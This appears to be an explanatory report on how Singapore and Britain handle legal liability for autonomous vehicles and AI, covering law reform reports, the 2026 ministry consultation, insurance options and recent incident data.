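### Recommendations and regulatory sanctions

The subcommittee explored how the 2018 offences and the workplace-safety duty might work, but recommended neither. The Singapore Academy of Law states on its project page that the report "does not seek to advance one approach over others". The subcommittee's firm positions were to review the laws on intentional harm, reject legal personality for now, and support explainability and testing. It also thought that if Parliament creates new negligence offences for AI, it would be prudent to confine them to specific high-risk uses, define the duties precisely, or both.

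The report was more definite about when to avoid criminal law. It suggested that the preferred response to breaches "may well predominantly be a regulatory, non-criminal one". Its examples were an autonomous car that runs a red light despite being designed to obey traffic law, and trading systems that collude without their owners' knowledge. A regulator could order improvements, impose a civil fine or suspend the company's approval. The aim would be to correct the fault before it causes more harm, much as engineers debug a program.

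Singapore already uses criminal penalties to enforce safety rules in aviation and construction, and civil financial penalties under its data protection law. The subcommittee also cited Australia's law reform commission, which had warned that calling ordinary regulatory breaches crimes weakens the stigma of a conviction. The preference for non-criminal enforcement is sensible when a vehicle runs a red light and hurts nobody, but less satisfying after a death, when an improvement notice may seem a small response. The transport ministry's 2026 proposals do include criminal offences.

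### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The subcommittee drew heavily on a December 2020 consultation by the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. The commissions proposed that a single company should vouch for the safety of each self-driving vehicle and answer to a regulator when something went wrong. They proposed new criminal offences only for serious wrongdoing, chiefly by companies that misled the regulator or withheld safety information. The commissions published their final recommendations in January 2022. According to TaxiPoint, the minister Simon Lightwood has said that the resulting statute follows those recommendations.

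The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the responsible company an authorised self-driving entity. If its vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the government can order changes, fine the company or require it to compensate other road users, without proving that anyone was careless. Section 24 makes it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information or to fail to provide required information. Individuals face up to five years in prison. Under section 25, the maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

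The subcommittee had understood the commissions to be targeting dishonesty. Section 24 goes further, since the prosecution does not have to prove that the company knew its information was false. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Like the workplace-safety model, this puts the burden of proving good practice on the company, although the duty concerns honest reporting rather than the accident itself. Senior managers who consented to the offence or connived in it are also liable. The Act omits the consultation's suggestion that managers might also be liable for neglect.

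British law also uses the term user-in-charge, which in the Singapore report identifies a human who may be liable. In the British Act, however, the user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not doing so, and who is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The academic comparison of the two countries' approaches stressed that this period must be long enough for a distracted person to understand the situation, because people are poor at supervising machines that seldom fail. It recommended compulsory training and a special licence.

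Much of the British scheme has yet to start. Permits for automated passenger services became legally available on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorising self-driving vehicles.

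## Singapore policy after the reports, 2021 to December 2026

Singapore does not yet have an equivalent of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. After the two reports, the government extended its road trials of autonomous vehicles and relied on compulsory insurance to protect the public. It began consulting on a permanent law for these vehicles in May 2026 and intends to introduce one in 2027.

### Longer trials and voluntary AI guidance

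The regulatory sandbox that Parliament created in 2017 was due to end in August 2022. In 2021 the government introduced a bill to extend it to August 2027 so that companies could run more trials, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Factsheet*. Amy Khor presented the extension to Parliament on 11 May (*Speech by Senior Minister of State for Transport*, 2021), three months after the criminal liability report came out.

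The extension did not settle who would be liable for an accident. In September 2025, Singapore still had no specific liability rules for autonomous vehicles, according to *Singapore's autonomous vehicle vision takes shape* (2025), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. Negligence law would apply, but no Singapore court had yet applied it to an accident involving an autonomous vehicle.

Parliament does not appear to have enacted either of the Penal Code Review Committee's 2018 draft offences, or any other general offence of causing harm through AI. It has legislated against particular misuses instead, such as realistic deepfakes of election candidates, which it banned in 2024. If a careless developer's program injures someone, prosecutors still have to rely on the older negligence offences.

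For AI in general, the government has mostly issued voluntary guidance. Its 2024 framework for generative AI suggests dividing responsibility among companies according to how much control each has over a system. Under its 2026 framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, companies should keep humans accountable for what the agents do. Companies can use both frameworks when they write contracts and assign jobs, but neither gives an injured person a right to compensation or creates an offence. In October 2026 the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

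### Insurance and the January 2026 collision

In September 2025, shortly before trials of driverless shuttles began in the Punggol housing estate, Edward Chia, a member of parliament, asked how the government would address legal liability. *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Transport Ms Sun Xueling* (2025) dealt mainly with insurance. Sun said that every autonomous vehicle on the roads must have cover for death, injury and property damage to third parties, who would be compensated much as they are after an accident with a conventional vehicle. Compulsory insurance gives victims some reassurance, but it does not settle who is liable, which was Chia's question.

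An accident on 17 January 2026 showed how hard it can be to assign fault. A ComfortDelGro vehicle on a road test in Punggol detected an object beside the road and moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety operator, the employee on board who can take control, saw no reason for the manoeuvre and took over, but could not complete it in time, and the vehicle hit a road divider. According to the Land Transport Authority's *LTA Media Statement on Incident at Edgedale Plains on 17 January 2026* (2026), a simulation showed the vehicle would probably have finished the manoeuvre safely if the operator had not intervened.

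The simulation doesn't prove that the safety operator was careless. A reasonable person might well take the wheel when a vehicle changes lanes for no visible reason. The operator had only seconds to decide and didn't have the simulation's results. If the vehicle had hit a cyclist instead of a divider, a court would have had to decide whether to blame the operator for intervening or the company whose vehicle didn't show why it was changing lanes.

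Another member, Melvin Yong, asked how the government would protect workers who supervise these vehicles. Siow (2026), then the acting transport minister, replied in *Spotting System Faults in AVs, and Strengthening Investigation and Accountability Frameworks* that the government was reviewing the accountability framework and planned to set out the main parties' responsibilities in legislation. The same day, in *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses* (2026), Siow promised a similar review of liability and insurance.

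### The ministry's consultation

The Ministry of Transport consulted the public on a legislative framework for autonomous vehicles from 4 May to 30 June 2026. The consultation mainly covered vehicles at SAE levels 4 and 5. The ministry assumed that companies would run them in fleets, so it did not provide for private owners. Its *Launch of Public Consultation on Singapore's Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists separate responsibilities for two kinds of company and two kinds of worker.

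The **entity in charge of AV technology** is the company responsible for the vehicle's automated driving technology. It would need a licence, which would require it to meet local corporate requirements and demonstrate technical competence. The **fleet operator** runs the vehicles and would be responsible for operations and maintenance, including ensuring they have the right software updates. A safety operator on board would have to intervene when necessary, and a remote operator would have to respond to the system's alerts according to set procedures. Hamzah (2026), in *AVs on Singapore roads*, reported that the government was also considering vocational licences or certificates for both safety and remote operators.

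The ministry argued that responsibility should move from individuals to companies as vehicles become driverless, because individuals will have less control over them. During testing, however, safety operators could still commit an ordinary traffic offence if they cause an accident after the system prompts them to take over, for example by failing to take control within a reasonable time. This rule would not clearly cover the January collision, in which the safety operator seems to have acted without a prompt.

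In commercial service, a company that failed in its duties could have its licence suspended or revoked. The ministry also proposed criminal offences, including "provision of defective AV (incl. software)", for which the entity in charge of AV technology would be liable.

Splitting the duties between two companies makes it clearer what each must do, but it will not always be clear which company is responsible for an accident. Suppose the technology company issues an update with a hidden flaw, the fleet operator installs it promptly, and a shuttle then knocks down a cyclist. The fleet operator has done its duty by installing the update, and the technology company may say its testing was sound, but the cyclist still needs someone to pay the hospital bill.

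For level 3 cars, the ministry separately sought views on who should be liable for an accident that happens while control passes from the car to the human, and on whether to allow a set time for the handover, as Britain does.

### Three ways to pay victims

Vehicles in the sandbox are insured under the ordinary fault-based regime. Insurers settle claims using the State Courts' Motor Accident Guide or the Barometer of Liability Agreement, which apportion blame for common kinds of collision. The ministry wanted victims to receive money promptly even when the parties dispute fault, premiums to stay affordable, and insurance to cover new risks such as cyberattacks.

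Rajah & Tann's *MOT Consults on Proposed Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, sets out three options. If the injured cyclist's claim is worth S$50,000, they would work roughly as follows:

- **Option A, fault-based.** The shuttle's insurer must pay within a fixed time if nobody disputes the claim. If somebody does, the cyclist may face long court proceedings.
- **Option B, fault-based.** If the shuttle caused the accident, its insurer pays the full S$50,000 and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the software supplier. Recovery may be difficult, which could raise premiums.
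- **Option C, no-fault.** The shuttle's insurer always pays and recovers nothing from anyone else. The ministry saw a high risk that people would take less care, and that premiums would become exorbitant or insurers would refuse to cover the vehicles at all.

The ministry also worried about treating autonomous vehicles differently from ordinary ones. If it is easier to get compensation from a driverless vehicle's insurer, a driver who cannot avoid a crash might choose to hit that vehicle rather than another. But the ministry thought that treating victims more generously could be justifiable while the technology is new and the public is still deciding whether to trust it.

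Two further ideas are a statutory presumption and a safe harbour. Under the presumption, a court would assume a fact in the victim's favour unless the company disproved it, which would help victims who cannot get evidence. The safe harbour would protect companies from liability if they had met certain conditions, such as complying with an approved safety standard.

### The Academy's roundtable

On 19 May, the Academy held a closed discussion of the ministry's proposals with 16 lawyers who specialised in either personal injury and insurance or data protection and cybersecurity. Its submission of 30 June summarises their general consensus, though they were not always unanimous. The Academy says these views do not represent its own position.

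Most of the injury and insurance lawyers thought a victim should be able to claim from a single insured company, the fleet operator. The companies involved could then argue among themselves about who should bear the cost. Some of the data and cybersecurity lawyers disagreed that the fleet operator should pay first by default.

The injury and insurance lawyers preferred Option B. They opposed a no-fault scheme because they expected fraudulent claims, less careful behaviour and unsustainable insurance costs. They also opposed civil safe harbours, which would weaken victims' protection, but thought limited ones might be appropriate in criminal law.

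Their position on fault is less clear. They wanted to keep the fault-based regime but also thought a victim should have to prove only that the vehicle caused the injury, which is no-fault liability in the 2020 report's terms.

Whether the insurer must pay can depend on what "caused" means. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked lorry, and a driverless shuttle brakes as hard as it can but still hits her and breaks her arm. If "caused" means physically caused, the shuttle's insurer would have to pay even though the shuttle drove well and no company was at fault. But if it means that the shuttle drove badly by the standard of a human driver, the insurer would owe her nothing.

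The second meaning would make Option B fault-based, as the ministry labels it, and would fit the existing guides to apportioning blame, but the lawyers' reasoning points to the first. They generally thought a statutory presumption unnecessary because a victim would not have to explain why the vehicle behaved as it did. A victim who had to prove bad driving might still need a presumption, for example if the only video of the crash had been lost.

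The lawyers may have meant that fault should matter only at the second stage, when the insurer tries to recover its money. Their objection to no-fault schemes would then apply to Option C, which has no second stage. But if physical causation were enough under Option B, someone who deliberately stepped in front of a shuttle could claim under that option too. The insurer could seek to reduce the compensation for the claimant's own carelessness. The worry about fraud therefore counts against both options, and the new law will have to define causation carefully.

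The injury and insurance lawyers were clearer about the insurer's role. They said an insurer should not be able to refuse a claim because a software defect or a hacker caused the accident. They also objected to self-insurance, which the ministry was considering for large companies, because a company might set up a local subsidiary with too little money to meet claims, then close it and leave victims with nobody to pay them. This is a strong objection, since one company is made to pay first so that victims can rely on it.

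One participant thought it undesirable to criminalise the supply of defective software. Software needs regular patches, and any unpatched program could count as defective, so almost every supplier would risk prosecution at some point. The participant would punish only inordinate delay in fixing a serious defect, and thought punishment might be justifiable if the fleet operator knew about the defect and the available fix, and somebody was hurt or killed.

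This version is closer to the failure-to-stop offence drafted in 2018, which also depended on knowledge of the danger. It improves on an offence that depends only on the word "defective". But if it covered only fleet operators, it would not apply to a technology company that discovered a dangerous flaw and hid it from its customers.

Another participant questioned whether the law needs to distinguish between the two companies, since the fleet operator chooses the technology and can control its maintenance by contract. Another concern was that licensing the technology company might lead the public to believe that all its vehicles are safe.

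### Towards a law in 2027

After the consultation closed, Sun Xueling told an industry summit in July that the government was working towards a dedicated Act, with a cybersecurity framework to be phased in as the industry matures (*Opening Remarks by SMS Sun Xueling*, 2026). On 7 October Baey Yam Keng, minister of state for transport, said that the government aimed to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Kenderaan Berautonomi* (2026). The sandbox expires in August 2027, so the government will probably need to extend it again if the new law is not in force by then.

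Meanwhile the regulator has been using its existing powers. In November it told Grab, a ride-hailing company, to pause some of its testing after a vehicle trying out a new route in Punggol had a near miss with a schoolgirl (CNA, *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss*, 2026).

The Land Transport Authority published its first quarterly report on autonomous vehicles on 4 December 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reports that 30 approved vehicles had covered about 189,300 km and provided 35,600 passenger rides by the end of September. The authority listed seven incidents between July and 3 December, none of which injured anyone, and found that the autonomous vehicles were not at fault in two of them. Charlotte Lim's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (2026) reports that two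 incidents involved breaches of traffic rules.

The record is encouraging but too short to show how safe the vehicles are. They drove 98,700 km in the third quarter, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *陆交局发首份自驾车季度报告 今年来七起事故未造成人员伤亡* (2026), and had three incidents, or about one for every 33,000 km. One more or one fewer would change that rate by a third. Derryn Wong (2026), in *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, reported "zero accidents" in the first nine months. There were no injuries, but a vehicle did hit a road divider in January.

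### Evidence of the reports' influence

There is no clear public evidence that the government used either of the Academy's liability reports. The ministry's statement launching the consultation does not cite them, and neither do the ministers' replies of September 2025 and February 2026. Hamzah and Rajah & Tann do not mention the reports in their accounts of the consultation paper. The ministry named its experience with the sandbox and international best practice as sources for the planned law. Officials may still have read the reports, and a minister may have cited them in a parliamentary debate.

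The Academy's own submission does not cite the 2020 report either, even though Yeong, who now runs the Academy, helped prepare it. The most likely explanation is that the submission records what people said at one meeting. None of the 14 participants it names had been on the subcommittee.

The ministry's proposals do resemble parts of the reports:

| Subject | The reports of 2020 and 2021 | The ministry's proposals of 2026 |
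|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | Keep negligence, perhaps with features of other regimes | Two fault-based options and one no-fault option |
| Fleets | A stronger case for compensation by default | An option under which the vehicle's insurer pays first |
| New offences | If Parliament creates negligence offences, limit them to high-risk uses, define the duties precisely, or both | Offences specific to autonomous vehicles |
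| Enforcement | Mostly regulatory rather than criminal | Suspension or loss of a licence, together with criminal offences |

The closest match between the reports and later policy concerns fleets, which the subcommittee discussed only in a footnote. The ministry was also looking at British law, which had required insurers to pay first since the 2018 Act. The subcommittee had criticised the British model, so anyone who followed its reasoning closely would have had doubts about Option B.

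The other similarities are weaker evidence. A cautious ministry might keep the existing fault-based regime without any outside advice. Transport regulators commonly suspend licences and order improvements, so the ministry did not need the 2021 report to suggest these measures. The report also deserves little credit for the absence of a general AI offence, because the Penal Code Review Committee had already called such legislation premature in 2018.
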